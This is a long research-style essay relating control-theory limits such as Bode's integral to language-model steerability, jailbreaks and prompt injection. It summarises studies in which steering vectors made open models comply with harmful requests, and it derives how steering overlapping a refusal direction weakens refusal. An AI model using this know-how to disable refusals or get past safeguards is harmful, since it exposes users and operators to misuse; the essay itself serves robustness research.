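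The theorem covers about as wide a class of controllers as it could. Fang and Zhu require that the loop has at least one step of delay and that the disturbance has a density and is independent of the loop's starting state. The controller and plant can otherwise be any functions of the past, including random ones. They point out that training a neural network as the controller does not avoid the bound, because the bound holds for every function the network might approximate.

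However, this inequality sets a lower bound and doesn't describe a trade-off, because a controller that reaches the bound at one step need not do worse at another. The bound also depends on randomness, which is an odd way to measure an attacker. If the attacker reuses a published jailbreak word for word, a defender who expects it faces no randomness. The exponent then goes to minus infinity, the bound drops to zero, and the theorem allows a perfect defence.

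### Seeing the disturbance before it arrives

Feedback has a price because it acts late. If the controller gets a warning, the price falls, and Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, work out by how much. They give the controller a preview of the disturbance through a channel that carries at most *C* bits per step. An animal that sees or hears something before it makes contact has a preview of this kind. For a linear plant, Gaussian disturbances and any causal controller,

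(1/2π) ∫ log₂ *S*(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂|*p*ᵢ| − *C*.

Each bit of preview therefore lowers the limit by one bit. With a stable plant and *C* = 1, the controller can halve disturbances at every frequency. Martins and colleagues show that a scheme can reach this limit when the channel adds Gaussian noise and a stable linear controller is enough to stabilize the plant. The sender transmits only the unpredictable part of the disturbance, and the receiver subtracts its best estimate.

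Limited feedback has the opposite effect. If measurements reach the controller through a channel of capacity *C*_f, Martins gives a further bound, this time on the reduction alone:

(1/2π) ∫ min{log₂ *S*(ω), 0} dω ≥ Σ log₂|*p*ᵢ| − *C*_f.

A plant with one unstable pole at 2 needs one bit per step to stay stable. If three bits per step are available, two remain for suppressing disturbances. That would be enough to reduce them by a factor of 16 over half of the frequency range, but no more, even if the designer accepted huge amplification in the other half.

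The preview result is important to the analogy because a language model reads its whole prompt before it writes a word. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry nearly 17 bits, and the model receives all of them. When a web page contains a prompt injection, the agent has the full text of the injection before it responds. The model's problem is failing to recognize that text as an attack, whereas Bode's theorem is about receiving information too late.

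### Matching the parts

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to describe language models in terms of control theory. In its description, the model is the plant, and the weights determine how it behaves. The state is the text so far, which grows by one token at each step. If somebody supplies that token, it is a control input *u*. Otherwise, the model generates it.

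This description is reasonable, but *u* includes both an operator's instruction and an attacker's sentence. The table below uses a manual split between commands and disturbances.

| Part of the loop | Text generation | Agent in an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The model | The software or machinery it acts on |
| Controller | Whatever edits the text or internal state in response to the output | The model and any monitor around it |
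| Disturbance | Hostile text, chance in choosing tokens | Hostile web pages, faults, other people's actions |
| Frequency | No natural meaning | Meaningful if the environment gives numerical signals |
| Loop | Each new token joins the input | Actions change what the agent reads next |
| Conserved total | None known | Bode's, for a linear plant under feedback |

The theorem doesn't apply to **a single forward pass**. The model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, and nothing returns to the input, so there is no sensitivity function and no Bode integral. Systems without feedback can easily reduce every disturbance at once, just as turning down a volume control reduces all frequencies. Other theorems may still limit a single pass, and some concern classifiers and language models directly.

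Text generation has a loop, since the model takes its own tokens as input, but this loop is part of the plant (the system to be controlled). Similarly, a pendulum's position depends on where it was a moment ago, even with no controller. A sensitivity function requires a controller that somebody could switch off, such as a monitor that checks the text and intervenes.

The main obstacle to extending the theorem to a model with such a monitor is that the entropy argument relies on the controller only being able to add a correction to the disturbance. Tokens don't add like numbers, and a monitor can delete a sentence or replace the entire answer with a fixed refusal, which removes all the variety that the attacker's text produced. The controller in the conservation law can't do this, because adding a number to a signal never erases it. The monitor may refuse innocent requests by mistake, but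 how often depends on how good it is.

A provider can also hold back an answer until the monitor has finished checking it, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its computer finishes a calculation. If the provider instead shows the text as the model writes it, the monitor acts somewhat late, because the user will already have read any text it withdraws.

The theorem's use of frequency is also a problem. Bode's formula applies only to systems that respond the same way at every moment, but an inserted sentence can have different effects at the start of a conversation and after fifty pages. One could score each token for harmfulness and analyze the scores by frequency. This would at least give a numerical signal in which slow persuasion looks different from a sudden command, but someone would still have to prove that a fixed total like the one in Bode's formula exists for that signal.

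**An agent** comes closest to the systems the theorem covers, because its environment responds to its actions and often keeps changing while it decides what to do next. If a language model controls a physical process by reading its measurements, the results of Martins and colleagues and of Fang and Zhu apply to it directly, as they do to any other controller. A language model flying the X-29 would face the same unstable pole as the flight computer did. But the disturbances in that theorem are external ones, such as gusts of wind, whereas a jailbreak changes the controller itself. The theorems hold for whichever controller is in place and don't cover how easily one controller can be turned into another.

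For an agent that browses the web, hostile text is more like sensor noise, which passes through the complementary sensitivity *T*. Emami-Naeini and de Roover also derive an integral for *T*, whose value depends on the plant's zeros, the values at which its response is zero. This integral also compares one frequency with another. Web pages have no frequencies, and a trade-off between frequencies would not relate an operator's control to an attacker's anyway.

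Fang also assumes that the disturbance doesn't depend on the loop's response. This holds for wind, but not for an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request.

The capacity limit may carry over best, at least informally. A human overseer who can only approve or reject an agent's actions sends at most one bit per action, and no rule for using that bit will let the overseer correct an agent that goes wrong in many different ways at once. This limit applies to authorized control, and letting the overseer send more bits per action relaxes it.

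Engineers who use language models to control physical systems mostly keep them out of the fast control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the system stable on a millisecond timescale. The survey treats the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost data packet and a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. If the model picks a setting that is off by δ, and the controller's output changes by at most *L* per unit change in the setting, the physical system receives an input error of at most *L*‖δ‖. A loop that tolerates small input errors will then stay near its target.

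Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each design needs its own proof. The weak point for security is the size of δ, since they assume a bound on how often large errors happen. Engineers might estimate such a bound from ordinary use, but an attacker would look for inputs that make the error large.

### Feedback controllers inside a model

Some researchers have put a real controller inside a language model. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the model's layers as moments in time. The usual steering vector, the difference between average internal states on two contrasting sets of prompts, serves as the error *r*(*k*) at layer *k*. Ordinary activation steering is then a *proportional* controller, because it adds a multiple of the error. Nguyen and colleagues use the standard industrial design, a proportional-integral-derivative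 (PID) controller:

*u*(*k*) = *K*_p *r*(*k*) + *K*_i [*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k*−1)] + *K*_d [*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k*−1)].

The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone, whereas a proportional controller leaves some error under a steady disturbance. The third resists rapid change to limit the overshoot that the second tends to cause.

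Their proofs start from an equation for the average error *ē*:

*ē*(*k*+1) = *A*(*k*)[*ē*(*k*) − *u*(*k*)] + *w*(*k*).

*A*(*k*) describes how layer *k* stretches or shrinks small differences, averaged over the prompts, and the disturbance *w*(*k*) is what this average leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues prove *input-to-state stability*, which means that a bounded *w* leads to a bounded error. For the version without the derivative term, they need a limit *M* on how much any layer stretches differences, a limit *q* < 1 on the stretching that remains after the proportional correction, and an integral gain small enough that *q* + *M*‖*K*_i‖ < 1. If layers stretch differences by at most 1.5 times and *K*_p = 0.6, then *q* = 0.6 and the integral gain must be below about 0.27. The integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions the correction can reach. They also prove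 that some positive derivative gain keeps the loop stable, and that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

The method works somewhat better than the earlier methods it was compared with. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 5.80 percent to 0.72 percent, while the best earlier method cut it to 1.21 percent. The model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 65.3 to 64.5. In another experiment, the method was used to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with requests it would normally refuse. The attack success rate reached 94.85 percent, against 93.26 percent for plain difference-in-means steering. Better control therefore helps anyone who can steer the model, including an attacker, though in this case the attacker needs access to the model's internal state.

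These guarantees don't cover jailbreak prompts. The controller operates only while the researchers build the steering vectors, and it responds to an error averaged over a fixed set of training prompts. When a user later sends a jailbreak, the model adds these precomputed vectors, and nothing measures the new error or responds to it.

Nguyen and colleagues prove stability but don't derive a sensitivity integral. Their equation is simple enough to calculate one for a toy model with a single direction, in which every layer multiplies differences by *A* = 0.8 and the controller is proportional with *K*_p = 0.5. A disturbance that stays constant from layer to layer has a third of the effect it would have without control, while one that changes sign at every layer has 1.29 times the effect. Averaged over all frequencies, log₂|*S*| is exactly zero, so this toy model obeys Bode's theorem.

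But it obeys the theorem only if we measure the error just before each correction. If we measure it just after, the error is half as large at every frequency. The two figures become 0.17 and 0.64, the average falls to minus one bit, and no frequency is amplified. The waterbed effect came from the delay between a disturbance and the next correction. A real model also has only a few dozen layers, all different. It's hard to see how an attacker would write a prompt whose effect alternates from layer to layer, or why that would be useful.

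Another method, linear semantic control (LiSeCo), does respond to the user's prompt. As Nosrati and colleagues describe it, a simple classifier called a *probe* scores the model's internal state at each layer, for instance for toxicity. If the score falls outside an allowed range, LiSeCo calculates the smallest change to the state that brings the score back, and applies it before the next layer runs. This guarantees that the score ends up in range, but the text may still be harmful because the probe can be wrong. Nosrati and colleagues note that the probe depends on labelled, representative training data. An attacker would look for prompts that the probe misjudges, and a better probe should leave fewer of them.

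### What a real analogue would need

Nobody appears to have published a sensitivity integral for a language model. Nosrati and colleagues cover controllability, observability and stability, and they report a theorem about which outputs a prompt of a given length can reach, but no such integral. Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem for language models in control loops. Bode's theorem assumes a stable loop, so researchers would normally prove stability before deriving a sensitivity integral. The research is new, and the lack of a published integral is not evidence that such a law is impossible. For now, Bode's theorem supports expecting a trade-off in language models only by analogy.

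To turn the analogy into a theorem, someone would first have to define sensitivity for a model. The definition could replace frequencies with kinds of input and compare how much each kind moves the model's behaviour with and without the operator's control. Bode's logarithm can't be copied directly, because in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, refusals of harmless requests fell to zero while compliance with harmful ones rose about 19-fold. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no finite increase elsewhere could balance.

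The measure would then need a total that depends on the base model and stays the same for every method of control. The weight given to each kind of input would also have to be fixed before the experiment. Bode's integral weights all frequencies equally, but prompts have no obvious equal weighting.

Existing steering methods rule out volume in the space of internal states as the conserved quantity. A transformation that preserves volume must stretch some directions if it squeezes others. Adding a fixed vector shifts all states equally, so it neither stretches nor squeezes anything at that layer. Its effects come from how later layers respond to the shifted state, and no known rule makes those responses balance. *Directional ablation*, which removes one direction from the internal state entirely, reduces the volume to zero without stretching any other direction.

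Last, the extension would need a proof that attackers can exploit the region where sensitivity rises. In Bode's setting, the designer can put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are small. Attackers, unlike wind, search for the sensitive region, which makes the adversarial case worse in one respect. But they can send only the inputs their channel allows, and they benefit from the extra sensitivity only if it changes the model's behaviour in a way that helps them. For example, a model could become far more sensitive to hostile text by refusing at the first hint of it, and the attacker would gain nothing.

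## Mathematical results on language models and classifiers

Theorems about trained models are based on probability and geometry rather than feedback. Several prove that a model must give something up, usually accuracy or helpfulness. Few use the term "steerability", so most need some reinterpretation before they apply to operators and attackers.

### Precedents from image classifiers

The oldest of these results concern image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. By 2018, researchers had noticed that training a classifier to resist such alterations tended to lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss is unavoidable for one invented kind of data.

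One proof uses data in which every example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time, and small alterations can't flip it. Many weak features each correlate slightly with the label, and their average predicts it more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature a little can make them all point to the wrong label. The altered example then looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If it is wrong on a share δ of ordinary examples, it can be right on at most 19δ of attacked ones. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary examples can therefore have at most 19 percent accuracy under attack.

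The proof applies only if the two classes overlap once the attacker has altered the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in experiments can usually change each pixel by only 0.031, far too little to make two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their proof assumes that we already know where each class lies, so it doesn't show how to train such a classifier. The networks they trained still lost accuracy, which they attribute to the training methods.

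*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the invented data doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. This seems right for an example whose strong feature was already misleading, because once the attacker moves the weak features too, all the evidence favours the other label and an ideal judge would change its answer.

A classifier can also be too robust, and this failure is the closest to a loss of steerability. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, then tested whether classifiers' answers changed too. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87 percent of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits that the researchers had redrawn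 by hand within that limit, its answers matched people's only 12 percent of the time. A language model would have the same fault if its response stayed the same after an operator added "not" to an instruction.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how distance is measured. The same problem arises when a count of characters is used to measure differences in meaning. They also prove that building a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

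### Prompts as evidence

The best-known theorem about jailbreaks treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues like the bad source are

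[α/(1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*)].

A sentence more typical of the bad source raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues call the sources *β-distinguishable* if a sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average, however much bad text came before it. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by roughly *e*^β.

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source scores at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Their theorem says that some prompt then brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than

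(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, they suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 6 and ε = 0.1, four sentences are still enough.

Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 1.15 sentences to the required prompt. Generating a thousand replies to every prompt and showing the user only the best one would add the same amount, (ln 1000)/β, by another of the paper's theorems. Training that makes a behaviour very rare without removing it therefore gives little protection against somebody who can write a long prompt. The theorem doesn't cover a behaviour with α = 0.

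β is in the denominator, so a sharper separation between good and bad text shortens the attack. If the model has two very distinct styles, one sentence is strong evidence of which style to continue. If the styles blur into each other, the attacker has to supply more.

This could make some safety training counterproductive. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, the estimated β was about five times larger after RLHF than before it, for both behaviours tested. If the ε term is negligible, ln(1/α) would also have to grow fivefold to keep the attack as long as before. For example, training would have to reduce a bad source's weight from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Wolf and colleagues present the effect of RLHF as a conjecture. The broader idea that better alignment can make a model easier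 to misalign is sometimes called the alignment paradox.

Another of their theorems is more relevant to steerability and covers conversations in which an operator's well-behaved system prompt comes before the attacker's text. Each sentence of the system prompt adds about β′/β sentences to the length of the attack that the theorem guarantees, ignoring smaller terms. β′ is an upper limit on how far the operator's sentences shift the log-odds towards good behaviour on average, and β is a lower limit on how far the attacker's sentences shift them back. These quantities are close to authorized and unauthorized steerability, and the mathematics does not determine one from the other. If β′ = 30 and β = 3, each sentence of the system prompt would make the guaranteed attack about ten sentences longer.

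Wolf and colleagues estimate the ratio at 1.5 for one behaviour, but they take both numbers from text that the badly behaved model wrote, so they don't measure the operator's pull directly. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest attack, so a higher limit doesn't prove that the model is safer.

### How much the mixture assumption already contains

Any model can be written as a mixture, but it is a strong assumption that a single bad source keeps a fixed positive weight and stays bad after every prompt.

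The theorem's assumption is strong. The formula for *P* implies that *P*(*s*) is at least α*P*₋(*s*) for every text *s*. If we take logarithms and average over texts from the bad source, the gaps between its predictions and the model's, added up over all the sentences, can't exceed ln(1/α). With ln(1/α) = 18, the total is at most 18 however long the text is, so after enough bad text the model's predictions have to be almost the same as the bad source's. A model therefore meets the assumption only if it eventually imitates bad text, which is most of what the theorem concludes.

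A model might give a refusal at least a 50 percent chance after every sentence, whatever came before. The gap between that model and a bad source that never refuses is at least ln 2, or 0.69, per sentence, so the total passes 18 after 26 sentences. No bad source of this kind can have a fixed positive weight in the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to the model.

The theory does not establish whether real models slide into bad behavior, so Wolf and colleagues tested one, Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy of it to behave badly, sampled text from the copy, and fed this text to the original chat model. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the prompt grew. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from the fitted values of α and β. An aligning prompt delayed the bad behavior by about one sentence.

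The published values of α and β don't all describe one consistent split of one model. To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues used the original chat model as the *good source*, and its gap from the bad model stayed above 20. In the experiment on sliding, they used the same chat model as the *whole mixture*, and the gap shrank. Differences in prompt formatting may explain why the two results differ. They acknowledge that they used stand-ins because nobody can extract the true sources from a model.

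The theorem also assumes that the model is fixed and that people can influence it only through the prompt. It doesn't cover systems that filter the model's replies or let an operator change the model's internal state while it runs.

### Steering vectors and helpfulness

Activation steering makes exactly that kind of change. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, ask what it gains and what it costs. Let *B* be the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, let *B*₀ be its value without steering, and let *r* be the size of the steering vector. Their first theorem gives a lower limit:

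*B* ≥ tanh(Δλ*r* + arctanh *B*₀).

Δ measures how cleanly the steering separates aligned from misaligned answers at the model's last layer, and λ converts the size of the vector into the size of the change at that layer. The hyperbolic tangent converts log-odds into a difference of probabilities. Each unit of *r* adds at least 2Δλ to the log-odds of an aligned answer. With Δλ = 1, a model that gives aligned answers 25 percent of the time rises to at least 71 percent at *r* = 1 and 95 percent at *r* = 2. The gain is roughly linear at first and levels off as the probability approaches 1.

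Helpfulness here is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The vector should have no particular relation to that question, so the proof treats its effect on the leading candidate answers as random noise. Noise raises some wrong answers and lowers others, and to first order these effects cancel. But the model computes probabilities from exponentials, and an exponential gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall. A small surplus for wrong answers remains, proportional to the noise squared. Because the noise grows with *r*, the loss grows with *r*². If *P*₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the second theorem gives an upper limit of

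*P*₀ / [*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) *c* (1 + *k*²*r*²/2)].

*k* sets how fast the loss grows, and *c* describes how tight the limit is. Wolf and colleagues fitted values of *k* from 0.33 to 0.66 and found *c* to be at most 0.5.

With those values, the theorem proves less than "helpfulness falls quadratically" suggests. If *P*₀ = 0.8, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, it proves a loss of helpfulness only once *r* passes about 2.8. At *r* = 2.5, the upper limit on helpfulness is 0.82, which is above the unsteered score of 0.8, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering that strongly without any loss. At *r* = 10, the limit is 0.37, less than half the unsteered score. The limit holds only with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of leading candidate answers, so for ten candidates the probability is 80 percent.

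The evidence for a loss at small *r* comes from measurements. On Llama 2 13B and its chat version, scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks peaked near *r* = 0 and fell on both sides, roughly following the predicted curve. At *r* = 2.5, the vectors had already turned the measured behaviour from negative to positive, while the loss of knowledge was still modest.

In this theory, more control makes the model less helpful. Robustness increases when the vector points towards refusal, because the model then gives more aligned answers to hostile requests as well. Wolf and colleagues point out that a large enough vector produces an aligned answer to any attack, provided that it still separates good answers from bad ones when the attack is present. Under a strict trade-off between steerability and robustness, robustness would fall instead. The same formula works when the vector's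 sign is reversed, and the researchers used it to make the chat model comply with harmful instructions, but an attacker who can only type has no access to the vector.

They attribute the loss of helpfulness to this way of steering. Ordinary training also changes internal states, but in many small steps that can take other abilities into account, so it doesn't necessarily add random noise to unrelated answers.

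The two papers are compatible if prompts and vectors both act on the same log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests this idea by modelling the log-odds as the sum of a starting preference, the evidence from examples in the prompt, and a term proportional to the size of the steering vector. The formula predicts how many examples will switch the language model from one behaviour to another at each steering strength, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed switching points.

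If the terms add, we can estimate how much hostile text a vector offsets. A hostile sentence with β = 6 lowers the log-odds of good behaviour by about 6. With Δλ = 1, the operator needs three more units of *r* to cancel it. Resisting *n* such sentences takes a vector of size 3*n*, and for vectors that aren't too large, the loss of helpfulness grows with *n*². These numbers are only illustrative because the constants come from different experiments, but they suggest that a vector of fixed size can delay an attack but can't stop an attacker who can write unlimited text.

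### Theorems about refusal since 2024

More recent theorems use other assumptions to support the claim that jailbreaks are hard to eliminate. *Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a minimum probability that an attacker with a limited ability to shift the model's distribution of answers will find a successful prompt. This minimum rises with the attacker's ability. The paper calls the result "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than what the theorem shows. The theorem doesn't apply if the developer has already concentrated the model's answers in an extremely safe region.

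*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no external filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The researchers construct these models specially for the proof and admit that their behaviour may look contrived. The result rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. It also concerns the computation filtering requires rather than how well operators can steer a model.

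*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument about refusal. The argument concerns every tiny change to the numerical representation of a harmful request that the model refuses. Some changes alter how the model interprets the request. Others preserve its meaning, and ideally these would not affect the refusal. A *refusal-escape direction* is a change that preserves the harmful meaning but moves the model from refusing towards answering.

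Chen and colleagues trace these directions to particular parts of the network. Some come from fixed parts, such as the step that rescales internal states to a standard size. To remove the directions completely, the flexible parts would have to cancel those contributions exactly for every request in some region of harmful inputs, while still producing good answers to harmless requests.

The conflict follows from a fact about *analytic* functions, the very smooth functions that power series describe. If two of them agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region where both are defined. Exact cancellation on harmful inputs therefore also determines what the flexible parts do on harmless inputs. If good answers to harmless inputs require different behavior from those parts, no setting of the weights can produce both those answers and exact cancellation on harmful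 inputs.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the word "exact". The function 1/(1 + *e*^(−100*x*)) is analytic, so it can't equal zero throughout any interval without being zero everywhere. But it is about two billionths at *x* = −0.2 and almost exactly 1 at *x* = 0.2. A network's escape directions could likewise be too small for any attacker to use, while the network still behaves quite differently on harmless requests. The theorem sets no minimum for the remaining vulnerability and no rate at which safety trades off against usefulness. It also assumes that the two jobs require different behaviour.

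In the accompanying experiments, Chen and colleagues tested five open models against five jailbreak methods, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination. They gradually turned each refused prompt into its jailbreak by blending the two prompts' numerical representations. Many models began to comply in the first half of the blend, sometimes in the first 5 percent. At the points they examined, almost all of the local movement towards compliance was along escape directions.

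The paper's choice of reference makes this result less surprising. It defines the meaning-related direction as whatever affected refusal in the original prompt, then inserts blank positions where the jailbreak's extra words will go. Any influence of those positions on refusal therefore counts as an escape direction by definition. The experiments do show that inserted text affects refusal, but a model that takes instructions by prompt could hardly avoid responding to some of it.

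*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider debate and finds mixed evidence on whether trade-offs between safety and performance are fundamental. It cites the theorem about long prompts as evidence that they are. As counterevidence, it cites Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method that improved both safety and performance scores over standard RLHF. The newer theorems don't settle the question, because each depends on conditions that a designer may be able to change.

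### A floor when attackers share the channel

None of these papers works out what follows if attackers can send exactly the same inputs as operators. The derivation takes a few lines and doesn't depend on how the model works.

Choose a behaviour and let *f*(*s*) be how often the model shows it when its whole input is *s*. Operators can send any input in a set *O*, and attackers can send any input in a set *A*. Define each group's *reach* as the largest value of *f* over its set minus the smallest. If *A* contains everything in *O*, attackers can choose the same two extremes as operators, and perhaps more extreme ones. Therefore

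attackers' reach ≥ operators' reach.

Suppose operators can move a model's refusal rate on some topic anywhere between 5 and 60 percent, a reach of 55 points. No defence that preserves this control can reduce the attackers' reach below 55 points. If attackers have a reach of 95 points, a better model could remove 40 of them without reducing the operators' control. Operators could also gain 20 points of reach without increasing the attackers' reach. The inequality sets a minimum for the attackers' reach but does not fix the sum of the two reaches. In terms of the three claims set out earlier, this is a conditional frontier, which applies when operators and attackers share a channel.

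The floor matters only for behaviour that operators, but not users, may change. If operators can adjust only the tone of the replies, an attacker who imitates an operator can change only the tone.

The condition fails if operators have an input that attackers lack. In an ordinary chatbot, the user can add text after the system prompt but can't delete it, so the attacker's set of inputs is already smaller than the operator's. This may help very little in practice, because later text can sometimes override the system prompt. Anwar and colleagues list the lack of robust privilege levels in the model's input as one reason jailbreaks and prompt injections may be so hard to eliminate.

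A separate input helps only as far as the model's internal state reflects the difference. Suppose an attacker copies an operator's instruction word for word, and the best possible test on the model's internal state can tell the copy from the original 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rate of any later behaviour can then differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two. If the original works 95 percent of the time, the copy works at least 75 percent of the time. If the best test were right 99 percent of the time, the difference could be as large as 98 points, but the model would still have to learn to respond differently to the two.

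An operator without a separate input can get some of the same protection by putting a long random password before each genuine instruction. The inequality still formally holds, because attackers could in principle type the same characters, but they would have to guess them. The password gives no protection if the model reveals it or obeys instructions that come without it.

### When a steering vector changes refusal

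An operator who steers a model through its internal state has an input that ordinary users lack, so the floor doesn't apply. Steering can still accidentally weaken the model's defences. Another short calculation, also not from the papers above, shows what determines the damage.

Suppose the model refuses when a score *w*·*h* is above some threshold. Here *h* is the internal state, *w* is a fixed direction of length 1, and the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. An operator adds *a* times a vector *v*, also of length 1. The new score is

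*w*·(*h* + *av*) = *w*·*h* + *a*(*w*·*v*).

Steering moves every request's refusal score by the same amount, *a*(*w*·*v*), where *w*·*v* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero, and even a very strong vector leaves this refusal score unchanged. Steering makes the model refuse more if the directions are the same and less if they are opposite. The harm therefore depends on the directions' overlap as well as the vector's strength, and it is negative when steering increases refusal.

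In a space with *d* dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√*d*, ignoring sign. Llama-3-8B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 1/64. A random vector of strength 10 would typically raise or lower the refusal score by only 0.16.

The protection weakens as operators gain more controls. If they can add any combination of *m* independent random directions, the component of *w* in the span of those directions has a typical length of √(*m*/*d*).

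| Independent directions under the operator's control | Typical part of the refusal direction within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 41 | 10% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 100% |

An operator who controls the whole space also controls refusal. Even if the operator never uses that control, anyone who steals the operator's access can switch refusal off.

Developers build steering vectors from examples, not at random, and a vector built from harmless examples of compliance can easily overlap substantially with the direction that suppresses refusal. This would explain what Xiong and colleagues found when they steered a chatbot towards compliance, although only measuring the overlap in steered models can confirm it.

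A small shift in scores can also increase compliance with some harmful requests much more than with others. Suppose the scores for each type of request are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Openly harmful requests score 4 above the threshold on average, while jailbreaks, which people write to look innocent, score only 1 above it. Before steering, the model fulfils about 0.003 percent of the openly harmful requests and 16 percent of the jailbreaks. If steering lowers every score by 1, the model fulfils 0.13 percent of the openly harmful requests and 50 percent of the jailbreaks. A developer who tested only openly harmful requests would see almost no change. The weakness to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found in their steered models fits this pattern.

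The simplest repair is to subtract from *v* its component along *w*. This shortens the vector by about 0.01 percent if the cosine is 1/64 and by 13 percent if it is 0.5. The operator loses only the part of the control that acted on refusal, but that may be all the control they wanted if the purpose is to make the model refuse less, as with an overcautious chatbot.

A fixed vector lowers the score of a harmful request as much as that of a harmless one, so the operator needs a change that depends on the request. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns to steer models towards refusal under a *null-space constraint*, which requires steering to have no effect on a chosen set of inputs. Such a method can in principle increase refusals of harmful requests without affecting harmless ones, so more control need not reduce robustness.

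Both the calculation and the repair rely on a single refusal score at a single layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so a vector orthogonal to *w* at the layer where the operator adds it may still affect refusal further on. Refusal may also depend on several directions. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports problems with simple steering of refusal in models that write out their reasoning before answering. For such models, removing one overlap may not be enough, and developers would have to test the steered model with actual attacks.

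## Experiments that steer a model's activations and then attack it

Researchers can test whether a steering vector weakens refusal by steering a model for a harmless purpose, sending it harmful requests and counting how many more it fulfils than it does without steering. Several groups published such experiments in 2026, all on open-weight models, because steering requires access to a model's internal state.

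### Vectors built from harmless data

Xiong and colleagues tested three open models with two kinds of vector, one for compliance and one that makes a model answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. To build the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then extracted the main direction that separates the internal states for the two openings. The JSON vector is the average difference between the internal states for 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON.

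They checked each vector on 100 new prompts of the relevant kind. They then sent the models 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through an adaptive attack, a program that keeps revising a request based on the model's replies. The exchange rate in the table is how many points attack success rose for each point gained on the harmless task.

| Model and vector | Harmless task | Attack success, direct | Attack success, adaptive | Exchange rate, direct | Exchange rate, adaptive |
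|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, compliance | refusals 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, compliance | refusals 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-7B, compliance | refusals 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
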